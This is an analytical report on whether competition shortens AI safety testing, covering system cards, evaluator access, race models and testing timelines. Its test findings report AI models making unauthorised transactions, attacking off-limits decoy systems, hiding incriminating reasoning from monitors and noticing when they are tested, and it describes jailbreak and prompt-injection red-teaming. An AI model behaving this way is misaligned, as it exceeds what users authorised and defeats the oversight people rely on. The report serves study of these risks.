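# Speed against safety testing at AI developers, and what publishing system limitations has achieved

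## Pre-deployment testing, release decisions and published limitations

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers of large AI models test each major model before releasing it to the public, a practice called pre-deployment testing. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as finding unknown security flaws in software or helping someone make a biological weapon. They also look for bad behavior, such as claiming to have finished work that is unfinished, and for gaps in the safeguards, which are the refusals and filters meant to prevent misuse.

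AI developers gain by releasing before their rivals, a situation known as a development race. Testing takes time, so the race appears to conflict with it. One question is whether competition actually makes testing shorter or less thorough. After testing, developers publish reports that include what the model does badly, and a second question is whether publishing those limitations changes what developers, users or regulators do.

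### One model from training to release

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Developers test a model during training using checkpoints, which are versions saved at different points in the process. During Astra's development, OpenAI came to suspect that the model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. This safety framework is the company's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Two days before the release, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

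The evidence came partly from automated tests. On ExploitBench, where a model has to write working attacks for known flaws, Astra scored 100%. A perfect score can mean that the answers were in the model's training data, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

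Testing mattered even before any customer saw the model, because OpenAI's own staff use new models for coding. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company held back wide staff access until the model had passed a set of alignment tests, which check whether a model keeps to what people have authorised it to do. Anthropic had taken a similar step in February 2026, when it held a 24-hour review for the first time before letting staff widely use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

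In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers try to talk the model out of its refusals (a jailbreak) or hide instructions in a web page or email that the model will read while working for someone else (a prompt injection). Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. The outside firm Gray Swan tried 1,810 prompt injections. With 15 attempts at each scenario, its attacks succeeded against Astra an estimated 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for Sol.

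Gray Swan was acting here as an external evaluator. Others include the research organisations METR and Apollo Research, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI had explained how it uses such groups in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Some run their own tests on early checkpoints, while others review the company's methods without repeating its experiments. Specialists such as biologists try their own scenarios and score how much the model helped. All these evaluators sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. It offers to pay them regardless of the result.

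OpenAI judged, after several weeks of delay and extra safeguards, that Astra's remaining risk was low enough under its own framework. Anthropic says its outside testers' input contributes to launch decisions, which is some way short of a veto. Developers can also limit a release. OpenAI gave Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and noted that its safety framework had not required this. OpenAI states in the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) that it began with a limited preview of the GPT-5.6 models at the US government's request.

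After release, OpenAI monitors Astra with automated classifiers that check its reasoning and actions while it works for customers and can halt a task that looks unauthorised. With each major release, the company also publishes a system card, a long report on safety tests, risks and safeguards, which it sometimes corrects. Nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the model's scores on a health test because it had set the test up incorrectly.

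### Why some tests go deeper than others

A test shows only the abilities that the tester managed to draw out of the model. Elicitation means drawing out the most a model can do by rewriting prompts, supplying tools, building the software that lets it carry out a long task, and rerunning everything when something breaks. Poor elicitation leads to false negatives, in which a model with a dangerous ability passes as safe. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) groups what outside testers need into access to the model, information about it, and time.

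With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. The developer may also provide a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes the model refuse, so that testers don't mistake a refusal for inability. Grey-box access exposes some of the model's internals. For instance, testers can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, which lets them estimate how likely a rare answer is without sampling thousands of times. They can also retrain the model on their own data to see what its safety training hides. White-box access gives testers full access to the model's internal computations and lets them examine the safety filters separately. Giving outsiders more access raises the risk that trade secrets or attack methods leak, which is the main reason developers give less than testers ask for.

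Testers also need computing power because a rare fault may appear only after many runs. If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A fault that appears once in 1,000 runs will escape 300 runs about 74% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes about 3,000 runs, and one run of a long task can be slow and expensive. OpenAI ran an experiment to find out how dangerous its downloadable model gpt-oss could become if criminals retrained it. Few organisations outside the large developers could have run this experiment, so OpenAI had outside assessors review its methods over several weeks.

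Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems and seldom have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The paper holds staffing constant, so a longer testing window (the time between a tester's first access and the release) means more expert hours. A larger team could presumably make up for some of the lost time. The argument is plausible, but it rests on published evaluation reports, earlier literature and discussions with experts, not on a trial in which two teams tested the same model under different deadlines.

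According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, METR had access to the model for 10 business days, half of what the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as adequate for most evaluations. METR ran three tasks of its own but relied mostly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It concluded that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, and stated that it had not set out to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. This conclusion is careful but depends heavily on the developer's own figures. Reading a developer's argument closely can still be valuable. When METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the report did not adequately support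 its conclusion, in part because a staff survey behind it provided little evidence about the overall risk.

External evaluators who want to finish before the release often have to start on a version that the developer is still changing. Later training can add abilities, remove them, or change what the model refuses. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. That test erred on the side of caution, but nothing guarantees that others will. Sometimes the mismatch is deliberate. Anthropic's biology experts generally worked with an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 because refusals would have hidden what the model knew. Anthropic describes that version as representative, but readers have to take its word for this.

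A longer evaluation window also has a drawback. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change a good deal in 20 business days, in which case the evaluators have thoroughly studied an earlier version.

### Why haste and harm can go together without one causing the other

Even if, across all major releases, the models with the shortest testing windows later did the most harm, this would not prove that competition had cut the testing short or that the shorter testing had caused the harm. A badly run company may both hurry and build poor safeguards. A popular type of product attracts both rivals and users, and more users produce more incidents however long the testing took. A company may also rush for reasons other than competition, such as a shortage of money.

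The bias can also run in the opposite direction. OpenAI delayed Astra because the model was dangerous, and Anthropic may skip its most laborious tests for models that do not advance the frontier. If many developers do the same, dangerous models will be tested for longer than harmless ones, and the figures could fail to show a real benefit of testing. Counts of known faults do not help much either, because developers that test harder find more faults.

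Better evidence would come from cases where competitive pressure changes and little else does, such as a developer with two similar models, only one of which has a rival about to launch. A law that lengthened the testing window for some models and not others would be a natural experiment on how testing time affects harm. It would not show whether competition had shortened the window.

### Limitations, model cards and system cards

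A limitation is a known way a system falls short of what someone might rely on it to do, or a known gap in the evidence about it. The Astra system card has examples of both. In simulated offices full of ambiguous instructions, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of tests, and in 4.3% when it had a policy telling it when to stop and ask the user. These tests were meant to be hard, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary use. OpenAI watches for misconduct partly by monitoring the reasoning that models write out as they work, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there.

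OpenAI gave Sol and Astra extremely hard hacking problems and planted easier targets nearby as decoys, which the models were not allowed to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that the test involved only two planted services, and that a score of zero does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. Anthropic has a related problem with Claude Mythos 5.2, which more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

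The practice of publishing a model's limitations goes back to 2019, when Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. The card was to be a page or two accompanying a trained model, listing its intended uses, its test results for different groups of people, and its caveats. The worry at the time was that a system, such as one that analysed faces, might work well on average but badly for some group, and that buyers couldn't tell. The model card was meant to give them the information to choose better.

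System cards came a few years later. OpenAI used the name for its reports on the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and on GPT-4 in 2023. They cover the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself, and they serve more to justify a release than to help a buyer choose. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 discusses the decision to deploy and how the model changes the company's overall assessment of risk. It runs to more than 200 pages, with a few paragraphs on the training data. *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read*, a newsletter article, compares the original idea to a nutrition label and attributes the departure from it to competitive pressure. The content has clearly changed, but the article gives no evidence for the cause and doesn't distinguish model cards from system cards.

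### From a published limitation to a changed outcome

Astra spent money without permission in 4.3% of tests. For disclosure of that figure to protect anyone, the testing has to be deep enough to find the fault, and OpenAI has to publish it. A company planning to let Astra make purchases then has to read that part of the card and understand that the figure comes from deliberately difficult tests and assumes the stop-and-ask policy is switched on. The company also has to act on the figure, by capping what the model may spend or choosing another product. To remove the fault for everyone, OpenAI has to fix it.

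For publishing a limitation to work, the limitation must be found, published, read, understood, acted on and answered by the developer. If each of these six steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all six would succeed only about a quarter of the time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe problems at several of these steps. Many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential, and those that are published often take an expert to interpret. Developers have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information. The findings also go out of date, sometimes within days, as the developer changes the system. Brundage and colleagues conclude that transparency alone is not enough, and they want independent auditors with access to confidential material. Their argument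 concerns where the process is likely to fail and does not measure how often it does.

Researchers have mostly measured one or two links at a time. Audits of system cards show what developers publish but little about who reads it. Experiments test whether readers understand and act on a document, though usually one that participants might never have opened on their own. Comparisons of a developer's conduct before and after publication address the last link, but the cause of any change is often unclear. For example, six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI expanded the system card's account of what an absence of failures does not establish. The change log gives no reason, so critics may have prompted the change, or the company may have reconsidered on its own. A developer that knows it will have to publish a fault may also fix it beforehand, in which case disclosure has worked but researchers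 have no published limitation to study.

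## Formal models and laboratory games of racing developers

Economists study races as games, in which each player chooses an action and each player's payoff depends on everyone's choices. A game can show the conditions under which a sensible company would cut its testing short, but not how long any real developer tests its models. Researchers can then check whether those conditions hold.

### Two developers and a choice of testing window

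This example uses made-up numbers. Two developers are about to release similar models, and each can test for one week or four. If they test for the same length of time, they split a prize of 100. Otherwise, the faster developer gets 80 and the slower one gets 20. A developer has a 20% chance of missing a severe fault after one week of testing and a 5% chance after four, and it loses 60 if it misses one. Its average loss from faults is therefore 12 with one week of testing and 3 with four.

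| | B tests for four weeks | B tests for one week |
|---|---|---|
| A tests for four weeks | A gets 47, B gets 47 | A gets 17, B gets 68 |
| A tests for one week | A gets 68, B gets 17 | A gets 38, B gets 38 |

Suppose B tests for four weeks. A gets 47 by also testing for four weeks and 68 by testing for only one. If B tests for one week, A gets 17 by testing for four weeks and 38 by testing for one. Each does better by testing for one week, whatever the other does, so they end up with 38 each, although they could have had 47 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its choice alone.

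Being quicker gains a developer 30 whatever its rival does, because it raises the developer's winnings from 50 to 80 or from 20 to 50. Three more weeks of testing lower the chance of missing a fault by 15 percentage points. If a fault costs *C*, longer testing is worthwhile only if 0.15 × *C* exceeds 30, which means *C* must be more than 200, twice the prize. Developers would also test for longer if the reward for speed were small enough. With the cost of a fault still at 60, longer testing cuts the expected loss by 9, so both developers would take the four weeks if the faster one won less than 59 of the 100.

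The example assumes that testing delays the release and that the market rewards whoever releases first. Most formal models of AI races make similar assumptions, so they can't be evidence that either is true.

### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the conflict between speed and safety when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (perfect safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions lower a team's score. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, in which case every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

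Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and no team knows even its own. A team that gives up a little safety improves its chance of winning but makes its own AI more dangerous. Balancing these effects, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), capped at 1, which is perfect safety. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 1/5, and the chance is 80%. A larger *μ* makes the race safer because skill matters more relative to risk-taking. With *μ* = 2 and *e* still 1, two teams take full precautions.

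When every team knows how capable the others are, the leader can be cautious only up to the point where the runner-up would rather drop its own precautions and overtake. If the leader is ahead by Δ and the level of enmity is *e*, that limit is *s* = Δ/*e*. Two teams with random capabilities between 0 and 1 are on average 1/3 apart, so at full enmity the chance of disaster averages 67%, compared with 50% when they know nothing. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues call it surprising that information adds to the danger.

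The finding depends on the set-up. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) compared races in which rivals know each other's capability with races in which each side knows only its own. Rivals who know each other's capability may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety to win. On balance, this knowledge made races less risky, except in highly decisive races, where a small lead nearly decides who wins. Both models concern knowledge of a rival's capability, not of a product's faults.

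### The number of competitors

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each new team brings its own capability. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead keep the industry's total resources fixed and have each firm divide its part between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms split the same resources, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to prove catastrophic.

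Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects building AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains why in an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Extra resources always speed up the race. Below the same number of firms, they also allow enough additional safety work to make the outcome less dangerous, but above it they make the outcome more dangerous. A government that rationed computing power could therefore increase the danger if only two or three developers were left.

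In an earlier model, by contrast, Polborn (2025) found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that further competitors make everyone less reckless. All players settle on the same level of activity, even if some value the prize more than others, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can last. A second developer increases the danger in both models, but they differ on the effect of later entrants. The number of companies in the market is therefore a poor guide to the pressure on testing unless one also knows what each newcomer brings and what it stands to win.

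### Shared disasters

The two-developer example shows why companies might not slow down even if a disaster could ruin all of them. In this version, the fault is now a disaster that costs each developer 300, whoever released the model. Its probability is 20% if either developer tests for one week and 5% if both test for four. Each developer's average loss is therefore 60 in the first case and 15 in the second.

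If both developers test for four weeks, each gets a payoff of 35. A developer that releases after one week while the other tests for four gets 20, so neither has a reason to release early. But if one is going to release after a week regardless, the other gets −10 by doing the same and −40 by testing for four weeks. Careful testing by both and hasty testing by both are therefore stable outcomes, and in the hasty case both companies knowingly race at a loss.

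Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, focuses on hasty deployment. Two players decide when to deploy AGI, and the winner takes nearly everything. Because a catastrophe would harm both players equally, that harm cancels out when a player compares deploying with waiting. A larger catastrophe therefore deters neither player and widens the range of conditions in which they deploy at an expected loss, which Tan calls the "suicide region". Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the harm from a misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first.

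These models differ over what a company's restraint achieves. If the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system a month later, waiting achieves nothing and Tan's result follows. Tan assumes that the rival accelerates whatever the company does, which is a strong assumption about companies that watch each other closely.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that respond to each other as they continually choose how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarize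 the danger of an all-out race as the effective hazard *λ*, the constant risk that would make racing as attractive as it is under the actual, changing risk.

If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race and no lasting restraint is possible in equilibria where they respond only to the current state of the race. If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing (keeping capability in step with safety) is. Between these limits, both racing and pacing are possible, and both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In one worked case, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 1/2, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. A firm slightly in the lead gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races on, and 0.3396 if it slows down until its rival catches up while the rival races throughout. This small difference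 is enough to keep the race going. Slowing down would be the better choice if the rival were also ready to slow down once it caught up.

Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier. With *g* at 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller hazard is enough to stop the race. The firms cannot affect *g*, however. They choose how fast to develop, not how much to test, so a longer testing window matters in this model only if it slows the most advanced system.

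Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see a rival's model only when the rival deploys it. A firm that breaks an informal agreement to hold back can then build a lead before anyone reacts. When hazards are moderate, firms keep holding back only if that delay is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite because their teams choose a safety level only once, so they can respond to news of a close rival only by cutting precautions. Firms that compete repeatedly can use the same knowledge to reward restraint and punish haste.

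### How much slower a common rule might be

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantifies a race among three AI labs. The model covers a "takeoff period", from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months when the labs race and 69 months under a common rule that has every lab devote the same share of its computing power to research, set to maximise their joint payoff.

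The labs go faster than they would under the common rule for two reasons. First, a lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Second, a catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three have at stake, but each lab considers only its own third of the damage its speed may cause.

Gan expresses the pressure as a hurdle, the amount of accumulated risk that another month of delay must remove before a lab will accept the delay. For racing labs the hurdle is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* the sensitivity of the contest to an early arrival, and *π* the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize. With Gan's numbers, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Ordinary impatience contributes 0.25 percentage points, the shared hazard 0.5 and the contest 7.5. Under the common rule, only the 0.25 points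 from impatience remain.

| | Computing power used for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 75% |
| Contest removed | 0.33% | 12% |
| Shared-hazard problem removed | 3.1% | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

The contest's share of the gap between racing and the common rule depends on whether one first removes the contest or the labs' neglect of some of the hazard they add. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap, and stretches the takeoff period to 55 months. If each lab first has to count all the hazard it adds, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. The two forces multiply each other because a lab that counts a third of the risk in effect triples the weight of every private benefit of speed, including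 its chance at the prize. Removing either force therefore eliminates most of their combined effect. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap, or 44% if a full-speed race carries a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%.

Complete sharing of findings would slow the labs to the pace of the common rule. If every lab published its capability research immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also bring forward the whole industry's arrival and raise the whole industry's risk in the same proportion, so a lab would give the two the same relative weight as the common rule. In practice, labs that publish do so after a delay and keep some of their work private, and rivals abroad can read what they publish. In *The IAEA Solution*, an earlier model, the leader shares some of its discoveries in return for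 a laggard's agreement not to pursue one kind of technology.

Most of Gan's inputs are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets *κ* so that they would choose to. Gan therefore assumes the speed of the race and derives the 69 months. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of *κ* makes labs race that fast. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median general estimates of 5 to 10%, but he expects a higher figure for a full-speed takeoff.

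Safety work in this model stays fixed at 5% of computing power, so labs never cut it under pressure. When Gan raises it to 25% at every lab, racing labs increase capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Gan uses this result to argue that the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety audits from September 2026, would lower the risk somewhat without slowing the race. This result suggests that more testing might make companies feel able to move faster in other ways.

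Restraint by a single company achieves fairly little in Gan's model. If one lab adopts the 0.06% research share that the common rule sets, its two rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the risk reduction it would get if all three were bound. The economists at Chicago are more hopeful about a company that can credibly commit to going slowly, because its competitors should slow down too. The rivals in Gan's model do slow down, but not by much.

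### Customers, courts and shared prizes

Competition could also lengthen testing. In another version of the illustrative example, three additional weeks of testing cost a developer 5 in lost sales. A monopolist might lose only 10 from a severe fault, because its customers have nowhere else to go. Longer testing would save it only 1.5 on average, so it releases after a week. If customers have a second supplier, a fault drives many of them away and costs the developer 60. Longer testing then saves 9 on average, which justifies losing 5 in sales as long as being first brings in less than 4.

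This argument relies on customers noticing bad faults and caring more about them than about having the newest model. It is more convincing for some harms than for others. Trout (2025) reviewed the economics of accidents in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and found that market forces reinforce legal liability for small risks and for product accidents, where buyers have reason to avoid an unsafe seller. They discipline sellers only weakly over catastrophes that harm third parties. A company will notice if its coding assistant deletes files, but it has much less reason to switch suppliers if the same model could help a stranger make a weapon. An accident at one AI company could also damage the reputations of the others, including those that were careful.

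Liability can in principle remove the suicide region. In Tan's model, it does so when a developer is privately liable for twice the catastrophe's cost to one player, which is the full cost to both. But a company cannot pay more than it has, and lawyers call a company that cannot pay its damages judgment-proof. In the original two-developer example, a fault had to cost a developer more than 200 to make longer testing worthwhile, while the most it could win was 80. Without other assets, it would go bankrupt long before damages reached 200, so raising them further would not change its decision. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes compulsory catastrophe insurance, ideally through a specialised insurer owned by the developers it covers, which would have reason to check their precautions before anything went wrong.

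Another approach is to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* models a race in which firms promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits, which makes losing less harmful to them. In the model, firms often gain by joining such an agreement, and more often when the competition is more dangerous. In the two-developer example, an agreement would have to cut the advantage of being first from 30 to less than 9, a reduction of more than 70%, for both developers to take the four weeks.

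### An experiment with people in a race

These models assume players who calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied real people instead in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company in a technological race. The main analysis covers 338 people.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately. If only one player chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 units and the other got 0.6. Both players got 2 units if they both chose Unsafe, and 1 unit if they both chose Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split them.

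Only the winner, or both players if they tied, then faced a possible setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who won after choosing Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions: people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, would influence their play. But people chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not significantly predict how they played.

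The structure of the game may explain part of the first failure. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move is enough to win. In a nine-round race, that move carries a 10% risk of a setback when the maximum risk is 90%, and about 7% when the maximum is 60%. Players who rarely chose Unsafe therefore faced similar choices in both groups. The groups differed much more when both players always chose Unsafe. Each could then expect about 27 units in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe. Many people played Unsafe far more often than was in their interest.

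The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people had played. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the other two in a simple comparison (the caption to the paper's main figure has this reversed, but the summary statistics confirm it). The difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for earlier moves and personal characteristics. The groups also differed in where their members came from, with 69% of the 10% group from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that people became more careful as the risk rose.

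The findings that gave the paper its title came from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns after the planned tests are done. The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to play Unsafe when their opponent had just done so. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. This is consistent with players responding to unsafe play in kind, but it doesn't prove that they did, because each player's moves depend on everything both have done before. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the figure as cause and effect.

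The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, players who were further ahead played Unsafe less, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). When the player had just played Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimate had the opposite sign. There is also a circularity, because playing Unsafe often tends to put people ahead. In the model the researchers had planned in advance, the effects of the opponent's last move and the player's position both narrowly missed significance at the 5% level.

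Fernández Domingos and Han also built a simulation in which players copy successful strategies, such as always playing Unsafe or repeating the opponent's last move. It reproduces the broad differences between the groups only when they add a good deal of random behaviour. When players respond strongly to payoffs, the simulation predicts almost no Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90%, whereas people played Unsafe 56% of the time.

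### From games to companies

Every participant in this experiment had a rival, and the reward for winning was the same in every group. The results therefore show how people behave in a race, but not whether the race itself made them less careful.

Earlier contest experiments come closer to that question because some of them varied the contest. In Fernández Domingos and Han's summary of this research, people often took more risk when doing so improved their standing relative to others, when they had little chance of winning, and when more of the reward went to the winner. That agrees with the models, in which giving most of the reward to the winner causes much of the harm, and it makes the pattern among people who had fallen behind more believable. The effects also varied with the rules, the participants' gender and whether they had won or lost before. Most of these experiments were one-off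 contests in which a risky choice affected only the player's own result. Zizzo's patent-race experiment of 2002 is more like AI development because it has repeated decisions and uncertain technical progress, but hurrying did not expose its players to a growing danger.

Companies differ from these participants in ways that could make them more or less cautious. A board deciding on a release has weeks to think and can consult lawyers, customers, regulators and a safety team. It also has billions at stake instead of a few pounds, and much of the harm from a bad decision would fall on other people. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, only the winner faced the danger, so players could stay safe by coming second, whereas a developer that releases second can still release a dangerous model.

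Players in these games also know which choice is unsafe and exactly how much risk it adds. Developers test because they don't know this, and a short testing window may leave them thinking that a model is safer than it is. In a more realistic experiment, some participants would develop a product alone and others would compete against a rival. Some of the products would have a hidden fault, and all participants would choose how long to look for faults before releasing.

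## How long developers and outside testers get before a release

In April 2025, eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside told the *Financial Times* that they now had "just days" to evaluate a new model. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and found worrying abilities only after two months, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), which summarises the story. This is probably the best-known evidence that competition cuts testing short. The figures that developers and evaluators have published are patchier and only partly agree with it.

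### What anonymous testers reported

The newspaper's sources were discussing o3, and some of them expected to have less than a week to test it. One called the change "reckless". The sources blamed competition from Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The testers knew their own deadlines firsthand, but outside testers, at least, do not attend the meetings where OpenAI sets a launch date, so they may know less about the reasons for those deadlines.

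They also complained that the tests had become shallower. OpenAI had promised to retrain its models on specialised data to see how much they could help someone make, for example, a biological weapon. The *Financial Times* found that it had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini included a result for GPT-4o after such retraining, but none for newer models. That omission is firmer evidence than an anonymous source's count of testing days, because anyone can check it in the published report.

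The two months with GPT-4 are harder to interpret. Few people had tested anything like it, so the testers presumably spent part of that time working out what to try. Later testers had ready-made tests to start from, but also had to test models that could do much more.

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. According to a *Washington Post* story carried by the Sun Journal, three anonymous people said that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. The company had invited employees to a launch party before those tests began, and the testers fitted them into a single week. An OpenAI representative, also anonymous, confirmed that the tests took a week and called the timing "squeezed", but said it was long enough to finish them. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

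OpenAI confirmed the one-week length, so it is better established than the *Financial Times* figures. The testing also included dry runs before that week, and the team had booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested.

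In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in California, and their complaint includes the compressed week of testing among its allegations. Those tests dealt with catastrophic risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, however, so more time for them might not have revealed how GPT-4o would behave over months of conversation with a suicidal teenager.

### The documented record

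miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the windows disclosed in system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did the research and the author spot-checked it, but most entries quote the original documents. The table below adds other published figures and labels the anonymous ones. It includes one refusal: Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and SecureBio is a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

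| Model and release | Tester | Length | Access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside testers | Six months | Not stated | Anonymous, in Jikguard |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Black-box | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months (inferred) | Successive snapshots | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI staff, on catastrophic risks | One week | Internal | Anonymous, confirmed by OpenAI, in Sun Journal |
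| o1-mini and o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 12 days and 6 days | Not stated | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | Not stated | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | miclchen |
| o3, April 2025 | Some testers | Under a week | Not stated | Anonymous, in Jikguard |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Not stated | miclchen |
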